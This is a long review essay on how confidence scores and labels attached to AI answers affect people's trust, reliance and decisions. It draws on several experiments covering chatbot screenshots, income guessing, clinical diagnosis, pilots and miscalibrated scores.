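In the experiment, each participant looked at one screenshot of a chat for at least 30 seconds. The user in the chat asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with 4 newtons of force across a frictionless surface, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a correct reply and others an incorrect one. The incorrect replies recommended daily watering in direct sunlight, gave 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, and recommended a starting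 dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

The reply came with one of five indicators or with none:

- a small label for high or low confidence
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- the label in a more prominent bubble
- icons of sources
- icons of sources plus a confident or hesitant sentence

Participants rated the reply's accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). They also rated their overall impression of the chatbot and how much they would trust its responses. After the next screen showed whether the reply was right, they rated trust and overall impression again.

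Replies with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those with low confidence got 3.62. This difference of 0.15 is small compared with the variation in individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Leaving ties aside, a random person from the high-confidence group would give a higher rating than a random person from the low-confidence group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence had no effect. The difference is statistically significant because more than 4,000 people saw some level of confidence, which is enough to detect very small effects.

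Whether a reply was correct made no more difference than this. Among the same participants, correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Most people presumably didn't know the starting dose of labetalol, so five times the right dose would look just as plausible to them.

High confidence also raised the ratings of wrong replies about as much as those of right ones, since the analysis found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness. The indicator therefore produced a little over-trust in wrong replies with high confidence and a little distrust of right replies with low confidence. The researchers had paired both confidence levels with both right and wrong replies, so the indicator carried no information about correctness. If a real system's scores were usually higher for right answers, the same small effect would more often move ratings in the right direction.

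The low-confidence rating of 3.62 is surprisingly high, between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate", even though some people in that group had just read that the chatbot was 30% confident. Anyone who took 30% as the chance that the reply was right should have thought it was probably wrong. Most participants seem to have judged the reply mainly by its content. But the accuracy scale can't show how they interpreted the confidence score, because "partially accurate" describes how much of a reply is right, not how likely it is to be right.

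### Numbers and labels

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague unless the chatbot explains how it arrived at the number. Interviewees often found "high confidence" enough for simple questions, but wanted the number for complicated or consequential ones.

In the experiment, trust before the reveal was highest with labels and lowest with percentages. The difference is again tiny. About 54% of the time, a random person who saw a label would report more trust than a random person who saw a percentage. This may be because "85%" implies a 15% chance of error, while a reader can take "high" to mean almost certain. The result could also depend on the numbers used, since the researchers tried only 85% and 30%.

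More trust isn't necessarily better. Many of the replies were wrong, and a format should lower people's trust in those.

Neither format changed average trust significantly compared with showing no indicator. People may still have responded to the indicators, because each average combines those who saw high confidence with those who saw low confidence, and a rise in one group could cancel out a fall in the other. The gap of 0.15 in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence is a better measure of the indicators' effect.

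Designers have had to choose between numbers and categories without much evidence. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends categories in general and numbers where people expect statistics. But words are ambiguous too. According to Fortune (2026), a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80% while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. Labels also lose information. If a product shows "high" for everything above 80%, an answer at 81% looks the same as one at 99%, even though the person with the sore knee might want to check only the first.

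### After people learn the answer

Once participants knew whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one. A randomly chosen participant who had seen a right reply now trusted the chatbot more than one who had seen a wrong reply about 91% of the time. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right reply and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one.

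The level of confidence still mattered a little. Averaged over right and wrong replies, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The size of this gap depended on whether the reply was right, and Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors damage trust most. The interviewees expected this. They considered low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, while one said of a confident error, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

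Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should therefore err towards low confidence, but this argument is weaker than it looks. People who saw high confidence may have started with more trust, which then had further to fall, and a larger fall doesn't show that they ended up trusting the chatbot less than the others did. The suggestion also doesn't account for under-reliance. Someone who ignores a correct answer because of its low score may never find out that it was correct, so measuring drops in trust would miss the harm. A single reveal also can't show whether people would learn to adjust for a chatbot whose scores are always too low.

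Topic affected initial trust more than the choice between labels and percentages did. People trusted the medical replies least and the gardening replies most. A randomly chosen person from the gardening group trusted the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person from the medical group about 57% of the time. Warren and colleagues also say that confidence indicators seemed to work less well for medical questions. Their analysis of perceived accuracy doesn't support this, because the effect of high or low confidence didn't differ significantly between topics. Still, people had some distrust of the correct labetalol dose that was unrelated to its score.

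All of these findings concern ratings. Participants didn't have to take a tablet, look up a dose or decide whether to pass the answer on, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people with no decision to make may have had little reason to pay attention to an indicator. Each person saw a single static screenshot, so they couldn't open a source or get used to the scores. The participants were all regular AI users from an American online panel. Four of the six authors list Meta as an affiliation, and Meta makes one of the nine chatbots in the survey.

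The replies were also short, and none contained ten or more claims. The competing readings of a percentage hardly differ for a question with one right answer, such as the one about the block.

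## Whether people follow the number, and whether their decisions improve

A score can change how people rate an answer without changing what they do, and a change in what they do isn't always an improvement. The argument for putting "85% confident" under an answer needs three premises:

1. People rely on the AI more when the score is high and less when it is low.
2. Right answers usually have higher scores than wrong ones.
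3. When the score is low, the person has something better to fall back on, such as their own knowledge, a colleague or a reliable source.

A confidence score doesn't change the decisions of people who ignore it. If the score is unrelated to correctness, people who follow it accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. People who reject a doubtful answer and guess instead may do worse than if they had accepted it. How closely the score tracks correctness depends on the model and the questions, but experiments with people can test whether they ignore the score and whether they replace doubtful answers with guesses.

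### Guessing incomes with a model's help

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found evidence in an income-guessing experiment that people follow the confidence score, but their decisions did not improve. The 72 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each person whose income they judged, they saw eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, each with the number of people out of ten with that attribute who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

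Half the participants saw a confidence score out of ten for each case. Separately, half saw the model's prediction before choosing between it and their own, while the others decided whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its prediction. Half also worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and knew that they had this information and the model didn't. These three conditions made eight combinations, with only nine people in each.

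People who saw scores used the model's prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Scores between 50% and 80% made little difference, although people seemed to rely on the model slightly less when the score was below 60%. Without scores, people relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, so they apparently couldn't tell which predictions were safer to rely on. High scores had the same effect on people who couldn't see the prediction.

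But the scores made no significant difference to final accuracy, although with 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with the model's 75%. If only the 40 main cases earned a bonus, the average bonus of $1.16 implies that about 70% of final answers were right. Participants would have done better on average by always following the model, so as a group they under-relied on it even with the score.

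### Why accuracy stayed flat

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, although the gap was smaller at the low levels. When the model was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so switching to its answer could correct few of their mistakes. When the model was unsure, people's own answers were no better than the model's.

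In a yes-or-no task, whenever a person and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let x be the number of disagreements in which the person is right, and y the number in which the model is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the person's total of right answers minus the model's is x − y. The person is therefore right in most of the disagreements in a band only if they are more accurate than the model in that band.

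Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 low-confidence cases right and a person gets 51. If they disagree on 40 cases, the model is right in 22 of those and the person in 18. Someone who keeps their own answer because the score is low will get four fewer cases right than someone who always follows the model. Decisions can therefore get worse even when the score is perfectly calibrated and the person responds to it as its designers hoped.

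Telling participants someone's marital status, which the model didn't have, didn't help either. The model was almost as accurate without it (83% on test data, compared with 84%), which suggests that it gave participants little advantage. Zhang and colleagues expect scores to be more useful where people and AI make different mistakes, but their experiment didn't create that situation.

An experiment can also make any display look helpful if its AI is much more accurate than the participants. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier study of deception detection by Lai and Tan, in which people were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. Everything Lai and Tan added to the display made people accept more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong, and accuracy rose simply because most of the predictions were right.

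### Does behaviour follow the score?

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that confidence scores had much less effect on behaviour in a far larger experiment. Its 1,224 participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each made 40 predictions and could change each one after seeing a model's prediction and confidence score. The researchers also told participants how accurate the model had been on earlier data (60% or 90%) and, halfway through, how accurate it had been on the first 20 cases (55% or 95%).

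High confidence scores made people believe the predictions more. Some participants used a model that was right in 55% of the first 20 cases. Among them, those who saw high scores thought the model's predictions were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be right than those who saw low scores on the same predictions. Those who saw high scores also switched to the model's answer slightly more often, but this difference could have been due to chance.

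In the second half, the level of the scores had no detectable effect on switching, but the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases had a large effect. In random pairs of one person whose model had got 95% right and one whose model had got 55% right, the first person switched more often about 70% of the time. Twenty cases are not much evidence, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too heavily on such a record.

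They suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate, so a score may matter more when it is the only information about performance. But Zhang and colleagues' participants still followed high scores, even though they had learned the model's accuracy on the last ten practice cases and got feedback after every main case.

The design of the two experiments may explain more of the difference. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each person either only low scores (0.5 to 0.8) or only high ones (0.8 to 1), so they measured whether people follow a generally confident model more often than a less confident one. The first premise is about how one person responds when scores vary widely from case to case, as they did in the income experiment.

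More recent work with a language model confirms that people respond to such variation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check eight factual claims with an AI that judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say the claim needed more research. The experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

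Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those with certainty below 50%, even though the percentage did not indicate whether a verdict was correct. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong at each level.

Even so, participants used the low-certainty verdicts surprisingly often. The AI judged one claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty. The researchers calculated certainty from how widely the model's probability was spread between "true" and "false", so the figure was not the chance that the verdict was right. Anyone who read it that way should have rejected the verdict, because the opposite verdict would have had a 69% chance of being right. Participants may have sensed that the number meant something else, or found the verdict convincing for other reasons.

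Evidence from clinicians is similar but weaker. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) studied 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, as they diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then saw an AI's suggestions without scores, and in three further rounds also saw its probability for each diagnosis. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

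The researchers counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence. Low-confidence suggestions reduced clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 on a five-point scale, compared with suggestions that had no score. Clinicians also spent about 50% longer on the low-confidence suggestions. High confidence didn't significantly raise trust or agreement, although the researchers claim in their abstract that trust rose substantially.

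It is unclear whether the scores improved diagnosis. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.015 under high confidence, which they attribute to over-reliance, and by 0.087 under low confidence. They report the smaller fall as statistically significant and the larger one as far from significant. For both to be true, the estimate of the larger fall would have to be about 30 times less precise, which is hard to believe within the same analysis, so the table may contain an error.

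The design is also a problem because every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences. And the researchers didn't assign high and low scores at random. The AI presumably gave difficult images lower scores, and clinicians would examine those images for longer whatever the score.

People may also respond unevenly to equal steps on the scale. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, a change in probability near certainty affects people more than an equal change in the middle of the scale. This might help explain why people in the income experiment responded mainly to scores above 80%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers used prospect theory to adjust a calibrated model's scores. People may therefore miss some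 of the benefit of a good score because of how they react to the number, even when they have a better alternative to fall back on.

### Personal cut-offs

Some people turn a confidence percentage into a simple rule. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and foreign policy. Most of them saw a language model's answer to each of 60 questions, and many also saw a confidence score. The researchers first tried answers from GPT-3.5, but switched to a weaker model, Mistral 7B, because people accepted nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers.

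They compared several kinds of score, with about 20 people in each version of the experiment. Some scores came from a model they had trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer was right. People who saw these scores agreed with the AI more often when the score was higher. Others saw a random number between 0% and 100% and mostly didn't let it affect their decisions. Participants found out after each question whether they were right, so they could notice that the random scores were useless. Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers judged only eight claims, which may be why an uninformative number influenced them.

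The people who did worst on the exam gained most from seeing scores, while average accuracy hardly changed. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary, and 20 people per version is too few to be sure who benefited. The study also used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. A current assistant would give far fewer wrong answers to questions like these, so people would gain less from rejecting them.

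At the end, participants could describe how they had used the scores. One became very sceptical below 50%. Another accepted almost any answer above 45% and thought the question through when the score was lower. A third was hesitant at first but became comfortable with anything above 40%. Others took their own knowledge into account. One rejected low-confidence answers only when they thought they knew a different answer, and another "relied on the AI regardless" when they had no idea.

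The fixed cut-offs are easy to use but wrong for many questions. On a question with four options, someone who has no idea of the answer has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If the AI's scores are well calibrated, that person should accept an answer scored at 35%, but would reject it under a 45% cut-off. Someone who is rightly 80% sure of a different answer should normally keep it when the AI's score is 60%, but would give it up under the same cut-off. A fixed cut-off can therefore lead people to rely too little on the AI when they know nothing about a question and too much when they know the subject well.

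A better cut-off is roughly the person's own chance of being right, which changes from question to question. The person who rejected low-confidence answers only when they knew a different answer was close to using this cut-off. People taking an exam must choose an answer, but the person with the sore knee can wait and look up the dose, so they might reasonably refuse to act on an answer even if its score were far higher than 45%.

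### Something better to fall back on

The clearest success for confidence information comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its own performance.

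The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Confidence information therefore improved both the outcome and the pilots' reliance on the system.

Unlike the participants in the income experiment, these pilots were experts and could see from the aircraft's behaviour whether their response was working. Someone guessing a stranger's income gets no such feedback until the decision is final. When the system's confidence dropped, the pilots had a reason to watch for trouble and time to try something else. The study is old and small, and its results may not carry over to people reading text, but it shows what can happen when the third premise holds.

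Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers could also open two documents that the AI had used for each verdict, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts but only 35.7% of the wrong ones. The certainty percentage can't explain this gap, because it was unrelated to correctness. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the percentage in only 31.0%.

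The documents are the most likely reason that people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but the experiment can't prove this because everyone had access to them. The experiment also had no group without percentages, so it is unclear whether an uninformative number did any harm overall. Participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts and sent more than a quarter of the right ones for further research.

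Often the only alternative to the AI's answer is the person's own judgement, and people give it a lot of weight. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people had first given a different answer from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For someone with an even chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%, and two would lower it to 25%. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the experiment, so it needs repeating. *Why not both?* (2023) found that reliance depended more on people's own confidence than on the model's.

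This is sensible only if people know when they are right. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examined data from 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, as one would expect, since they had more errors to correct.

Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more from AI advice. An improvement of one standard deviation in this measure went with an extra gain of 0.49 points, nearly as large as the average gain. Martin points out that this is an association and doesn't show the effect of training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better. The result was also weaker and not statistically significant with some other measures of calibration. Still, it suggests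 that the benefit of AI advice depends on the user's calibration as well as the AI's.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), who ran the original study of these radiologists, concluded in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gain Martin reported, because Martin turned each estimated probability into a yes-or-no diagnosis before scoring it. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information.

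The second mistake also comes from overlap in the information that people and AI use. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent, and a radiologist and an AI each put its probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their information is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if both are relying on the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who wrongly assumes independence will be too sure whenever the AI agrees with them, so someone who distrusts the AI when it disagrees can still over-trust it when it agrees.

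Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help. A hospital could in principle use confidence scores to choose between the two, so that no radiologist would have to weigh a score against their own opinion.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that including the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to such displays and more to who does which part of a task. But results varied widely between experiments, and the average may hide a benefit for people who could act on a low score if it combines them with people who could only guess.

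*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers newer and almost entirely different studies, found that people with AI help did better than people alone, but did not outperform whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. If the estimate from their bonuses is right, participants in the income experiment fit this pattern, since they finished above their own 65% but below the model's 75%. *AutoAnalysis* also found that AI help improved performance more when the AI alone was better than the person alone. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which lets each do what they are better at and means nobody has to decide whose judgement to accept on each answer.

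## Scores that are too high or too low, and whether people learn to correct them

If an assistant's scores were always ten points too high, users could correct them by subtracting ten, but they would first have to notice the error and work out its size. This matters for someone reading "85% confident" under an answer about ibuprofen, because language models' scores are often too high. Two experiments have tested whether people can make such corrections, and their results seem to contradict each other.

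### Ten points in either direction

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. They did ten practice tasks and then 30 more, and never found out which answers were right.

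The AI's answers came from a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone, and only the confidence scores differed between groups. The scores averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for the third, and individual scores were within 15 points of their group's average. "Well-calibrated" here means only that the average score matched the AI's overall accuracy.

When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's more often when its confidence scores were higher: 40% of the time when scores averaged 60%, 57% when they averaged 70%, and 70% when they averaged 80%. This fits Rechkemmer and Yin's suggestion that a score matters more when people don't also know how accurate the model has been. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

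Li and colleagues define the misuse rate as the percentage of tasks in which a participant switched to a wrong AI answer, and the disuse rate as the percentage in which a participant did not switch to a correct one. Inflated confidence scores raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and deflated scores raised disuse from 73% to 83%.

The disuse rates look high partly because of how the researchers count. The rate appears to be a share of all 21 main tasks in which the AI was right, including those in which the participant already had the same answer and didn't need to switch. People were right 65% of the time without help. If that also holds for these 21 tasks, they began with a wrong answer in about 7.3 of them. A disuse rate of 73% means that they switched to the AI's right answer in about 5.7 tasks, and a rate of 83% means about 3.5. People with calibrated scores therefore missed about a quarter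 of their chances to correct a wrong answer, while people with deflated scores missed about half, so the ten-point rise in the disuse rate understates how much under-reliance grew.

The misuse rate is harder to interpret because it's unclear what it is a share of. It can't be a share of all 30 tasks, because 41% of 30 is about 12 and the AI was wrong in only nine. It may be a share of those nine or of the participant's switches. Either way, people switched to two or three wrong answers when scores were calibrated and about four when they were inflated. Deflated scores didn't lower the misuse rate, which was 30%. If the rate is a share of switches, this could mean that people became warier of right and wrong answers alike.

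Scores that were too low reduced the benefit of the AI's help about as much as scores that were too high. The help raised accuracy by 11.9 points with calibrated scores, 7.2 points with inflated ones and 6.5 points with deflated ones. Starting from 65%, the calibrated group would have finished at about 77%, well above the AI's own 70%. Participants in the income-guessing experiment never beat their model. The difference may be that the mistakes of the AI in the photo experiment were scripted, so they weren't especially likely to fall on the photos that people also found hard.

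When asked whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of people who saw deflated scores and 26% of those who saw inflated ones answered correctly. Guessing would give 33%. Most thought the scores were about right, and they probably couldn't have known better, since they had only their own uncertain answers to compare with the AI's.

### A warning that replaced one error with another

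Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new people. This time, before the practice tasks, they showed participants a page saying whether the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident and explaining the term with an example. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming that they understood it. After each practice task, they were told whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they were told how accurate they and the AI had been. The 30 main tasks again had no feedback.

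Among participants with miscalibrated scores, 76% of those shown deflated scores and 74% of those shown inflated ones now identified the problem. The researchers had told them the answer a few minutes earlier, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Recognizing the problem also did little to improve participants' decisions.

| Average score | Warning and feedback | Switched when they disagreed | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
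|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The warning about inflated scores reduced misuse, but disuse rose and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Participants overcorrected. Someone who subtracts ten points from scores that average 80% should behave like someone who sees scores that average 70%. People who saw scores averaging 70% switched in 59% of disagreements, while those who got the warning switched in only 46%.

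The warning's wording may partly explain this. Its example of inflated scores was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. The example for deflated scores also had a 20-point gap, with 70% confidence and 90% accuracy. Anyone who took this example literally would have relied on the AI too much, but participants switched only slightly more often than people without the warning, and the difference could be due to chance.

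People who were warned that the AI's confidence scores were too low trusted its predictions less, even though the warning meant that the AI was better than its scores implied. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the accuracy of the predictions was 4.42, compared with 4.99 among people who saw deflated scores without a warning. With inflated scores, trust was 4.42 with the warning and 5.22 without it. The AI was equally accurate in every group.

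Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a colleague, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and low confidence looks like a lack of skill. A simpler explanation may be that participants learned one part of the system was faulty and concluded that the rest might be too. Those who trusted the scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65), which fits both explanations.

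The experiment leaves open whether warnings can work. It combined a warning with feedback, so we can't tell which lowered trust, and it estimated effects by comparing two separately recruited groups. The warning also didn't say how large the error was. "Subtract ten points from every score" might have worked better than "the AI is overconfident". Li and colleagues still think users need to know when scores are miscalibrated, and they oppose simply hiding the scores because people would lose useful information. But neither experiment included a group without scores, so it is unclear whether a score that is ten points off is worse than no score.

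### Fifty answers with instant feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can correct for bad scores very well under other conditions. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. Each participant did this 50 times in about nine minutes and earned a cent for every correct judgement.

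Looking carefully at the dots didn't help, because there were equal numbers of each colour, and the researchers set the AI to be "right" half the time. Participants could do better than chance only by working out what the scores meant. The researchers assigned each person to one of four kinds of score.

| Kind of score | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Accuracy in first ten trials | Accuracy in last ten trials |
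|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

When the AI's scores were overconfident, people at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and rejected 8% of its right ones. Both errors were low by the end, whereas the warning in Li and colleagues' experiment reduced one but increased the other.

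Reversed scores were much harder to learn to correct. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right. In the group with reversed scores, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People apparently find it easier to discover that a score is too high or too low than that a high score is a bad sign.

### How people reinterpret a score

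To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers model how a person converts the AI's score into a belief about whether the AI is right. They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher probabilities have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds.

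If c is the AI's score and v is the probability of being right that the person reads into it, the model is

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

The number b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their reading of every score. The number w is their sensitivity to differences between scores. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative w treats a higher score as a sign that the AI is less likely to be right.

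Li and Steyvers estimate that people started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85, so the average beginner reads it as log-odds of 0.60 − 0.69 × 0.85, or about 0.01, which is about 50%. The average beginner also reads 50% as about 65%, but reads high scores close to face value, such as 85% as 86%. Beginners therefore mostly over-trust low scores, which may help explain why Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers used nearly half of the verdicts with certainty below 50%.

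After 50 trials with overconfident scores, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. After 50 trials with underconfident scores, b had risen to 2.5 and w was again about 2.8. The table shows how people with these average values would read several scores.

| Score on the screen | Reading at the start | After overconfident scores | After underconfident scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1% | 53% |
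| 50% | 65% | 13% | 92% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 97% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 99% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

People learned to treat scores on either side of a cut-off very differently, rather than only subtracting a fixed amount from every score. This was sensible because the researchers had set the scores so that someone who knew the cut-off could judge 97% of the answers correctly. People who saw overconfident scores still put the cut-off slightly too low. They read a score of 70% as a 62% chance of being right, but by the experiment's design only about a quarter of the answers with that score were right.

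The model also updates b and w after each trial. The prediction error is g − v, where v is the person's reading and g is the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Baseline trust, b, changes by a learning rate times this error. Sensitivity, w, changes by another learning rate times the error times the log-odds of the score.

Suppose a beginner sees a score of 60%, reads it as 71%, and learns that the AI was wrong. The prediction error is −0.71. In the overconfident group, the average learning rate after a wrong answer was 0.46 for baseline trust (b) and only 0.05 for sensitivity (w), so b falls by 0.33, from 0.60 to 0.27, while w barely changes. The next time they see 60%, they read it as about 63%, eight points lower than before.

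People adjusted their baseline trust most after the kind of outcome that revealed the AI's bias. With overconfident scores, the learning rate was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With underconfident scores, it was much higher after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14).

In the same model, everyone who saw reversed scores started out expecting a high score to mean the AI was more likely to be right. Learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they had come to treat high scores as a sign of error, while non-learners, who never mastered the reversed scores, ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the scores. After a wrong AI answer, learners' sensitivity changed about 30 times as fast as non-learners' did.

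Overall, the model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements. Some of the misses may be due to people judging inconsistently in ways no rule could predict, but the model still describes groups better than any one person's next decision.

### Which experiment is more like using an assistant?

The two experiments' results are compatible, because participants got very different amounts of feedback to learn from. Li and Steyvers' participants got instant feedback on all 50 answers. Li and colleagues' participants got feedback on at most ten, then none on the 30 tasks that counted. Ten trials weren't enough for Li and Steyvers' participants either. Those who saw overconfident scores were right only 55% of the time over their first ten trials, barely better than chance.

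The error in the city experiment was also much harder to detect. Its AI was right in exactly seven of the ten practice tasks, while scores averaging 80% implied eight. If an AI is right 70% of the time, its observed accuracy over ten answers has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points (two standard errors), and it takes about 84 graded answers to bring that down to ten points. Even a careful statistician couldn't have told from the practice tasks whether the scores were inflated.

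In the dots experiment, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Participants could therefore find a cut-off that worked nearly every time, and each result gave them a clear hint about where it was. Real models' scores have AUROCs between roughly 0.5 and 0.96, depending on the model and the questions. With a weaker signal, many right answers have low scores and many wrong ones have high scores, so a user would need far more feedback to learn where the cut-off should be. The habits people formed in the dots experiment could also be harmful elsewhere, because someone who reads 90% as 99% would badly over-trust most chat assistants.

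Li and Steyvers' participants also had only the score to consider. People naming the city in each photo had their own opinion, which was right about two-thirds of the time, and had to weigh it against the AI's answer. A wrong final answer could have come from an inflated score, their own poor judgement or bad luck. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that the lack of independent judgement, the instant feedback and the single short session limit what their results imply.

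Ordinary use of an assistant is more like the city experiment in most of these respects. People usually have some knowledge of their own and rarely get feedback. The person with the sore knee might follow the advice, feel better and never find out whether the dose was right. Errors are also rarer than in either experiment. An assistant that is right 95% of the time makes only two or three mistakes in 50 answers, so even someone who checks every answer has very little to learn from.

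Most people don't check every answer, and which ones they check affects what they can learn. A user who checks only low-scored answers will find out when a low score was undeserved, so they may correct their distrust of low scores but continue to over-trust high ones. If they instead discard low-scored answers unchecked, they learn nothing about either kind of score. What users learn may also stop applying, because a score can mean something different after the AI is updated or on another kind of question.

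Some uses are closer to the dots experiment. A programmer who runs tests on an assistant's code sees within seconds whether it works, and may do this dozens of times a day. If each piece of code came with a score, the programmer could plausibly learn what 85% means for that assistant and that kind of code. Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct scores themselves, developers might safely put less effort into calibration. That seems reasonable for this programmer but not for someone who asks one medical question a month.

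### Why confident errors cost so much trust

People lose more trust in an AI when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence than when it gives a right answer with low confidence. In Warren and colleagues' survey experiment, people's ratings of chatbots after a single answer suggested this. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect over 60 answers in a betting game.

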